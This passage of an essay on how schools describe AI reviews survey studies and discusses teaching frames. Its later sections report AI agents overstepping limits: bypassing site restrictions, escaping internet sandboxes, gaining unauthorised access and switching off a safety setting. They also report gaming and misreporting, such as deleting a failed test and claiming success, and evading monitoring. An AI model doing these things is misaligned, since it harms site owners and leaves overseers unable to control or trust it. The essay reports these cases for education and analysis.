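A German survey did include a question about something like loss of control. *Understanding support for AI regulation* (Cremaschi, Lee and Leonelli, 2025) used telephone interviews with 1,506 people aged 14 and over, carried out for the German government in June 2023. About 70 percent strongly or somewhat agreed that they feared AI would become uncontrollable.

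The researchers built a Bayesian network, a diagram of which answers depend on which others, with a table of probabilities for each. Software inferred most of the connections from the data, but the researchers ruled some out in advance, such as an opinion about AI influencing a person's age or vote.

In Cremaschi and colleagues' network, 48 percent of people who strongly feared uncontrollable AI thought the EU's planned rules were not strict enough, compared with 14 to 17 percent of people who said they did not fear it. The network's probabilities imply that this fear explains only about 9 percent of the variance in whether a person calls the rules too lax. Cremaschi and colleagues report that it accounts for 87.7 percent of the variance in views on how strict the rules are, but that figure probably describes variation in the network's predictions, not in people's answers.

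The fear of losing control was also almost unrelated to whether people wanted legal requirements for AI at all, since 90 percent did. People may fear losing control because they think the rules are weak, rather than the other way around. 77 percent of respondents had not heard of the EU's rules, so many of their opinions on how strict the rules were may have been poorly informed.

The survey did not ask what people thought AI was, so "uncontrollable" could mean a system that ignores its instructions, which would fit the agent frame, or a flood of fake videos that nobody can stop, which would fit the tool frame. The data give some support to the second reading, because 56 percent of people who strongly agreed that AI would spread misinformation also strongly feared that it would become uncontrollable, compared with 40 percent of all respondents.

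### A human-like financial adviser

Reani, He and Bao (2026), in *Anthropomorphism on Risk Perception*, did measure part of a mental model, namely how human-like people found a chatbot. They had 1,256 people, mostly Americans, ask a chatbot how to invest their savings. They randomly varied its name ("David" or "bot#156"), picture (a man or a computer) and style (friendly or machine-like). Participants then rated how human it seemed, how much they trusted it, and how risky it would be to follow its advice.

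The friendly style made the chatbot seem a little more human (4.0 versus 3.7 on a seven-point scale), the photograph made a smaller difference, and the name made none. No version reliably changed trust, so the rest of the results are correlations between people's ratings, even though the study was an experiment.

Those correlations point in opposite directions. People who found the chatbot more human-like were more likely to think it competent, and people who thought it competent saw less risk in its advice. But at the same level of trust, people who found it more human-like saw slightly more risk, especially if they said they knew a lot about investing. Reani and colleagues emphasise the link through trust and conclude that human-like design indirectly reduces perceived risk. Overall, though, people who found the chatbot more human-like saw slightly more risk, with a correlation of 0.10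 on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one.

The risk was losing money on one investment, and the study included no questions about regulation. The study provides little evidence about public priorities, except that believing a system is like a person need not make it seem much more or less dangerous.

### Three frames, three kinds of rule

If people's picture of AI shapes their priorities, those who see it as a tool would rank rules on use first, those who see it as a mirror would rank audits for bias first, and those who see it as an agent would rank limits on autonomous systems first. No published study appears to have tested this by asking the same people what they think AI is and how they would rank these safeguards.

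| Study | Belief about AI | Perceived risk | What people want |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bullock and colleagues | Not measured, apart from trust | Harm in general | Slowing down, bans |
| Lundgren and Tallberg | Three facts; predictability of AI's effects | Risk or opportunity | Aim, author and reach of rules |
| Cremaschi and colleagues | Not measured | Fear that AI becomes uncontrollable | Legal requirements; strictness of EU rules |
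| Reani and colleagues | Human-likeness of one chatbot | One investment | Not measured |
| Pauketat and colleagues | Autonomy and feelings of an invented assistant | Harm in general | Bans |

Pauketat and colleagues came closest to testing this, since they changed what people believed about an AI system and then asked about policy. Describing their fictional assistant as autonomous raised perceived harm but did not reliably raise support for bans. They also cite an earlier study that better supports the theory, in which describing a robot as autonomous increased support for halting robotics research. But halting research is a very broad response, and someone who pictures AI as an agent may want robots to exist and have an off switch.

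Other surveys address parts of this question. *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (2024) reports national American surveys, begun in 2021, that cover both the minds people attribute to AI and the policies they support. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025) compares the views of the public and AI researchers on systems that could have experiences of their own. It found that 59 percent of the public and 46 percent of researchers thought such systems would be more dangerous to humanity than other AI systems, while 66 percent of the public and 41 percent of researchers wanted immediate regulation. As expected, the group that saw more danger wanted more regulation, but the two groups also differ in income, knowledge and what they stand to lose from regulation.

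The quickest available test would be to compare respondents' ideas of how chatbots work with the dangers they chose in Searchlight's public data, which no published analysis appears to have done. The 2,301 respondents are enough to reliably detect a gap of about seven percentage points in worry about loss of control between people who think a chatbot looks up answers in a database and people who think it predicts words. The comparison would show only a correlation.

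The predicted pattern may be faint even if the theory is right, because people who picture AI differently can want the same safeguard for different reasons. Quinnipiac University (2026) asked Americans who should read a medical scan if AI had proved more accurate than a human. Of those asked, 81 percent chose a combination of AI and a human, 14 percent only a human, and 3 percent only AI. People who see AI as a tool, a mirror or an agent would all choose the combination. Those who see a tool expect a doctor to be using it, those who see a mirror want a doctor to notice when the training data did not include patients like them, and those who see an agent want a person who can overrule it.

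### Trust, party, use and news

Any comparison of people with different mental models has to account for other differences between them, because simple comparisons can mislead. For example, in the data that Bullock and colleagues used, people who trusted governments more were less keen to slow AI down (a correlation of −0.28). But they also tended to trust AI companies and AI itself. Among people with similar trust in those, more trust in government went with slightly more support for slowing down.

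Lundgren and Tallberg found no relationship between trust in government and wanting AI regulated. The studies may disagree because most of the American score measured whether people think governments can regulate AI effectively, while the international survey measured confidence in government generally. In the international survey, greater trust was still associated with a stronger preference for having governments rather than firms write the rules. So trust may affect whom people want to regulate AI more than whether they want regulation.

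Party seems to matter less than one might expect in American politics. Travis M. found no significant effect of political alignment on overall concern about AI. In the 2023 data, more conservative Americans were slightly more likely to support bans, but the difference was no longer reliable after controlling for perceived risk. In Germany, 94 percent of people who intended to vote for the left wanted legal requirements for AI, compared with 88 percent on the right. Party could matter more if parties took clearer and more opposed positions on AI.

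Using AI could affect both a person's mental model and the safeguards they want. In Enock and Margetts' British data, weekly users were less worried about the risks than other people. In the American data, people with more exposure to AI systems and AI news were less keen on slowing AI down, but the difference disappeared once the researchers accounted for trust. So if a survey found that people who see AI as a tool want fewer limits on it, the reason might be that they use it every day and like it.

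Among Germans who had recently seen or heard something about AI in the media, 92 percent wanted legal requirements, compared with 82 percent of those who had not. Pauketat and colleagues found that describing an AI as able to feel had inconsistent effects on support for bans. They suggest that news coverage after ChatGPT's release may be one reason, and that the wording of their descriptions may be another.

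Social position also matters. Lundgren and Tallberg found that the preference for safety over innovation was 8.5 percentage points weaker among people with high education, a high income and a professional or managerial job than among people with none of these. The better-off group may also be more likely to work with AI agents, and so to think of AI as an agent. If a survey didn't account for this, thinking of AI as an agent could appear to make people care less about safety when the real cause was their jobs.

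### How many people a proper test needs

Randomly assigning people to different lessons would solve the problem of rival causes, but the experiment would have to be large. The following figures are assumptions, chosen to show the arithmetic. Suppose a lesson strengthens pupils' belief that AI systems pursue goals by 0.3 standard deviations. Suppose also that this belief and the priority pupils give to limits on autonomous systems have a correlation of 0.45. If the correlation were wholly causal, the lesson would move that priority by

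0.3 × 0.45 = 0.135 standard deviations.

The number of pupils needed in each group is roughly

*n* = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / *d*²

where *d* is the expected shift. The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5 percent, and the 0.84 gives an 80 percent chance of detecting a shift that really happens. For a shift of 0.135, *n* is about 860, or 1,720 pupils in all. The number rises steeply if the link is weaker.

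| Assumption (the lesson shifts the belief by 0.3) | Expected shift in priority | People needed per group |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation of 0.45, wholly causal | 0.135 | 860 |
| Correlation of 0.45, half of it causal | 0.068 | 3,450 |
| Correlation of 0.10, wholly causal | 0.03 | 17,400 |

The correlation of 0.45 is probably too high. It is the lowest that Pauketat and colleagues found between perceived harm and support for bans, and those two are more closely related than a belief about what AI is and a ranking of safeguards. The 0.10 is the correlation between human-likeness and perceived risk in the financial chatbot study.

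Pupils in the same class share a teacher and tend to answer alike, so a study that assigns whole classes to a version of the lesson needs more pupils than one that assigns pupils individually. If classes have 25 pupils and 5 percent of the variation in answers lies between classes, it needs 2.2 times as many. The most favourable case in the table would then require about 1,900 pupils in 76 classes for each version of the lesson. The largest of the school studies described earlier surveyed 205 pupils.

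The same arithmetic changes how to interpret the experiments on the invented assistant. In the experiment that varied only autonomy, perceived harm rose by 0.28 standard deviations and correlated at 0.51 with support for bans. If that link were entirely causal, support for bans would have risen by about 0.14 standard deviations. It rose by 0.12, but with only 254 participants, a rise of that size can't be distinguished from chance.

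The largest experiment, with 1,451 people, found almost no change in support for bans when AI was described as an agent. But that description raised perceived harm by only about 0.11 standard deviations. Even if the link between perceived harm and support for bans were entirely causal, support would have shifted by only about 0.06 standard deviations, and the experiment could reliably detect only shifts of about 0.15 or more. These results rule out a large effect of the agent frame on support for bans, but not a small one.

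If a lesson moved the belief by 0.6 standard deviations instead of 0.3, the study would need a quarter as many people, about 215 per group before allowing for pupils being grouped in classes. Asking about a particular system would probably help too. A pupil who has just learned why the furniture company's assistant switched off its safety setting has a reason to rank a lock on that setting above better staff training, but much less reason to change her mind about a global ban on sentient AI.

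## Is it accurate to teach that AI is only a tool?

Schools have to consider whether a description of AI is true, as well as what pupils might fear after hearing it. "AI is a tool" is easy to defend, because people build AI systems and use them for their own purposes. The advice in Hong Kong that AI is *only* an auxiliary tool is harder to defend, because "only" implies that the description leaves out nothing important.

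### Who has to answer for it

The best argument for teaching that AI is only a tool is that it keeps attention on the people responsible. Brookings' *Anthropomorphic AI terms create gaps in accountability* (2026), a commentary from the American think tank, applies this argument to laws and policies. The phrase "AI makes a decision" blurs the difference between a system producing an output and a person or institution acting on it. People also chose the training data, the objective and the place where the system would be used.

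Suppose a council's system scores benefit claims from 0 to 100 for signs of fraud, and staff stop payments for any score above 70. Someone who says "the AI stopped her payments" leaves out whoever set the threshold at 70. Brookings wants "decide" to be used only for people and institutions. It also wants lawmakers to replace "AI verifies identity" with a sentence that names the contractor running the face-matching program, the developer who trained it and the threshold for a match.

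Companies have already tried to shift blame onto software. Lin cites *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, in which a tribunal held the airline liable for wrong information its chatbot gave and rejected the suggestion that the chatbot could be separately responsible.

Human-like language can also shift blame away from a company without the company doing anything. *Anthropomorphism Is Breaking Our Ability to Judge AI* (Ball, 2026) gives an example. People used Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, to make sexualised images of women and girls, and several large news outlets reported that Grok had apologised or that xAI was fixing its safeguards. xAI had made no such statement, and its press office had answered questions with "legacy media lies". Grok had generated the apology after a user asked for a "heartfelt apology". Readers could easily have concluded that the company had admitted a fault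 and was dealing with it.

Lawyers made a similar mistake in a lawsuit against Google when they cited the Gemini chatbot's statement that a certain novel was in its training data. A person usually knows whether she has read a book, but Gemini cannot check what Google trained it on.

Calling AI a tool might also protect pupils from misplaced trust. Mishra and Henriksen (2026) point out in *The Mirror and the Black Box* that people normally treat fluent speech as a sign of knowledge and steady helpfulness as a sign of concern, because both are hard for people to fake. A language model produces both easily, so neither is much evidence that its answer is right. Brookings adds that some heavy users of personalised chatbots report more loneliness and emotional dependence over time, though lonely people may also be more likely to become heavy users. It is doubtful how much the word "tool" protects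 pupils, since Chen and colleagues' tool video didn't make adults any less likely to credit chatbots with minds.

Lessons that describe AI as a tool or a mirror cover harms that are happening now. The Grok images had real victims, and pupils are right to ask who released the product and who misused it.

### Systems that do what nobody asked

AI systems that carry out tasks make it harder to call AI only a tool. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases where Claude models submitted a sensitive form on a real website when they should not have, accessed data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to get past limits on a tool for fetching web pages. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies, and Anthropic judged the real-world impact to be minimal. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site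 Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that the company then cut live web access for its internal evaluations.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) sets out safeguards for research, staff use and public release. During research, OpenAI keeps models in sandboxes, or closed-off computing environments. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), the company trains models without an internet connection and can halt a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order.

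IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) reports that in September OpenAI paused work on its most capable models after an agent in a training run got past internet restrictions and reached a public chatbot. An ordinary tool like a power saw may have an emergency stop in case the operator slips, but OpenAI's monitoring also has to catch the system itself reaching a network it should not be able to reach.

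These cases come from developers' laboratory tests of unusual situations, but smaller departures from instructions also occur in everyday work. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) examined 8,600 real sessions with AI coding agents and found severe evasion of monitoring in about 2 percent of them, roughly 170 sessions, and severe misreporting of success in about as many. One agent, assigned to update a set of software tests, deleted a test it had failed to convert, then reported that the tests were converted. The sessions came from a public dataset and from the traffic of Zhang's own organisation, Transluce, so the rates may differ elsewhere.

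People who prefer the tool frame can reasonably reply that every such case leads back to a human mistake. In September Anthropic assessed four incidents in which its models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests. A set-up error had connected the models to the internet, although their instructions said there was no connection, and the company had left off the safeguards it puts on its products. Each run lasted about 10 to 34 hours. Anthropic found that the models took harmful actions while narrowly pursuing the assigned exercise, and it found no sign that they had goals beyond it.

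The mistake explains how the models reached the internet but not what they did there. When Anthropic recreated the most serious incident with the same set-up, newer models took harmful actions much less often than the original model had. The difference presumably comes from training, which people also control. But when Anthropic searched its training for what caused the faulty reasoning in that incident, it could not find a single cause. So people did make the system behave this way, but knowing that was not enough for its own developer to predict the behaviour.

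Pupils will hear about this in the news. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that both companies have slowed some releases and paused some training, which the industry calls "pacing". Someone who thinks of AI only as a tool could understand a product recall, but would struggle to see why a company should worry about what its tool does during testing. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* defines loss of control as risks from the inability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". To understand that definition, pupils need the idea that a system can keep acting in ways its operators don't want, which they won't get from being taught that AI is only a tool. They don't need to believe that the system has feelings or a grudge against people.

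Brookings lists the belief that AI systems "are beyond human control" among the misconceptions that human-like language encourages. That belief overstates the situation in 2026, because OpenAI was able to stop its models. But a pupil would also be wrong to conclude that control is automatic, because the agent had already got past the restrictions.

### Claims about performance and claims about understanding

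Teachers also tell pupils what AI cannot do. Many of these claims confuse what a system can achieve with what, if anything, it understands. Lin separates the two, arguing that current language models are competent at many tasks but lack human-like understanding, unified beliefs or intentions, and conscious experience.

"It only predicts the next word" is a fair description of each step, but it misleads pupils who take it as a limit on what the whole system can do. In an AI agent, a program runs some of the model's text as commands and adds the results to the text from which the model predicts what comes next. This cycle repeats, sometimes for hours. Similarly, a chess program can win a game even though it makes only one move at a time. The phrase also leaves out part of the training, in which developers adjust the model to favour answers that people prefer.

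The claim that AI lacks originality has support from the publisher SAGE and the Association for Psychological Science, whose policies, quoted by Lin, state that AI is unable to replicate "human creative and critical thinking". As a claim about results, this is out of date. AlphaEvolve, a system that uses a language model to propose and improve solutions, rediscovered the best-known answers to most of 67 mathematical problems and improved on several. Such systems do best when another program can check each attempt. Results are mixed on more open-ended tasks. Readers rated individual stories written with AI help as more creative, but those stories were also more similar to each other.

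AI's critical thinking is uneven too. PaperQA2, an agent that finds and reads scientific papers, answered questions about the research literature with 85.2 percent precision, compared with 73.8 percent for PhD-level experts who had full internet access and up to a week for each set of questions. But the Claude models in the security tests tended to disregard or misread evidence that they were on the real internet, which is a serious failure of critical thinking. A pupil who has seen a chatbot find a real flaw in her essay will not believe a teacher who says it can't, and she may then discount the teacher's better warnings.

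| Classroom claim | As a claim about performance | As a claim about understanding | Wording that is easier to defend |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI only predicts the next word | True of each step, misleading about whole systems | Doesn't settle the question | The model predicts text piece by piece, and programs can turn that text into actions |
| AI can't be original | False in some fields | Reasonable, if it means human imagination | AI can produce new work, but its usual answers tend to be alike |
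| AI lacks critical thinking | Too sweeping | Reasonable, on Lin's account | AI can find mistakes, and it can also make them and defend them |
| AI does what people tell it | Usually true | Not about understanding | AI usually follows instructions, but sometimes does things nobody asked for |

Mishra and Henriksen write that "for all practical purposes" these systems are sophisticated "stochastic parrots", a phrase for programs that stitch together likely words without reference to meaning. Lin, by contrast, counts the phrase as a misconception when people use it as a complete account. The phrase seems weakest for practical purposes, because a company deciding whether to give a system access to its customer database needs to know what the system might do with the data.

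### What each frame leaves out

Mishra and Henriksen arrange metaphors for generative AI in seven levels, from the purely mechanical to the godlike, and note what each level highlights and hides. The calculator and the Swiss army knife highlight AI's usefulness and hide its capacity for surprising output. The human-like level includes the agent, the friend, the intern and the "mansplainer", which hide AI's lack of real intention, consciousness and accountability.

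Loss of human control appears only at the top of the list, among the golem, the Terminator and the sorcerer's apprentice. A teacher who relied on this list could reasonably conclude that it belongs to mythology. The 2026 incidents were much more mundane and involved web forms, download limits and software tests. The list has no category for a system that pursues a goal without resembling a person or a god, although Brookings notes that "agent" had a similar technical meaning in early AI research.

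The mirror frame poorly fits systems that learn without copying people. AlphaGo Zero learned the board game Go by playing against itself, without records of human games, so its moves reflected the rules and its designers' methods more than any human player's habits. Language models start from human writing, but developers then change them. Lin's example is DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model whose developers built political censorship partly into the model and partly into filters around the official app. A pupil taught that AI reflects its data might blame DeepSeek's silence about the 1989 Tiananmen protests on gaps in the training text.

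Many AI systems are poorly described as agents. The camera program in the Beijing classroom only labels faces, so pupils learn little by asking what it is trying to achieve. If they look for goals in every system, they could fail to ask whose faces the developers used, which is the question that matters here.

### The furniture company's assistant, explained to a class

The AILit Framework's phrase "nonhuman tool" wouldn't help 13-year-olds understand why the assistant switched off its safety setting. An explanation that covers the assistant's behaviour could go like this:

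An AI agent is a program that a company builds around a language model. Someone types in a task. The model generates a command, the program runs it, and the result goes back into the model, which generates the next command. This continues until the model generates a message that the task is finished, or until someone stops it. Companies train these models partly by rewarding finished tasks, so if a safety setting blocks the task, the model may generate a command that switches the setting off, even though nobody asked for that. You can predict this without assuming that the program has feelings. The people who build and use the program are responsible for what it can access and for being able to stop it.

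The passage keeps to the Raspberry Pi Foundation's verbs and names the people responsible, as Brookings would want. It also restores the prediction that the Foundation's rules removed. The sentence about feelings deliberately claims only that the prediction doesn't depend on them, which leaves open whether an AI system could ever have any. The link to rewards is a simplification, because developers can't always trace a particular action to a particular part of training.

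It is also much longer than "AI is a tool", and few pupils would remember all of it. Two sentences could be enough for younger children: "This program keeps going until the job is finished, and sometimes it goes past a limit. People must always be able to switch it off."

### Feelings, fright and excuses

Some teachers will worry that "agent" suggests feelings whatever they say next. Pauketat and colleagues' experiments partly support this worry, but also suggest that mentioning feelings explicitly removes most of the problem. Lin would use words such as "intention" only for carefully specified roles within a system, as the classroom explanation is meant to do.

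Mishra and Henriksen doubt that explanation is enough to dispel the impression that AI has a mind. They compare this impression to the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which two lines of equal length still look unequal to someone who has measured them. They want teachers to choose metaphors deliberately, such as "autocomplete on adrenaline" instead of "a brilliant tutor". But if people still have the impression when they know better, a metaphor may well not remove it either. Pupils get it mainly from talking to chatbots, so a careful lesson on agents probably won't strengthen it much, nor will a lesson on tools do much to weaken it.

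Nobody has tested whether such lessons would frighten children, though the effect on adults in the same experiments was small. Many pupils would otherwise hear about these incidents from the news. Moon (2026) covers the October report under the alarming headline *Anthropic says its AI agents tried to break into government websites*. A lesson could add that the company judged the impact minimal and found these cases much less severe than its earlier security incidents. Pupils would still have some worry, which is reasonable.

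The objection that "agent" excuses companies is more serious, given what happened with Grok's apology. Anthropic's phrase "unintended model actions" is open to the same objection, because it presents the model as the one acting and refers to the company's part only through what it did not intend. A fuller description would be that Anthropic gave its models live web access during tests, and some of them got round websites' restrictions. That description doesn't excuse the company. Knowing that agents sometimes work around limits should make excuses harder, because a company that sells an agent with access to customer records can no longer say it had no warning.

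### One frame or several

If every frame leaves something out, it makes sense to teach more than one. Mishra and Henriksen want teachers to use their list of metaphors as a prompt for reflection, and to ask which metaphor they are offering a class before they introduce an AI tool. They think a good metaphor shows how the technology works, invites questions and serves the people who depend on it. A class could explain a single incident, such as the deleted customer records, with each frame and then discuss what each explanation missed. Geography teachers similarly use both a physical map and a political map of the same country.

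The doubts about teaching several descriptions of AI are mostly practical. Schools have few hours for AI, and a class that hears three descriptions in one lesson may remember none of them well. Some pupils may also treat the choice between them as a matter of taste. That would be a mistake, because the descriptions lead to different predictions about whether an AI assistant will stop at a locked setting, and anyone can check which prediction comes true.

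No published study seems to have compared pupils who learned one frame with pupils who learned several. Korea's 2020 elective provides little evidence, since its textbooks mostly kept agents and bias in separate units. Age probably matters too. The tool frame alone may work well for a seven-year-old, as long as the teacher doesn't say AI is "only" a tool. By 13 or so, many pupils will have used AI systems that take actions for them, and a teacher with one spare hour could use it to discuss a real case of a system doing something nobody had asked for.
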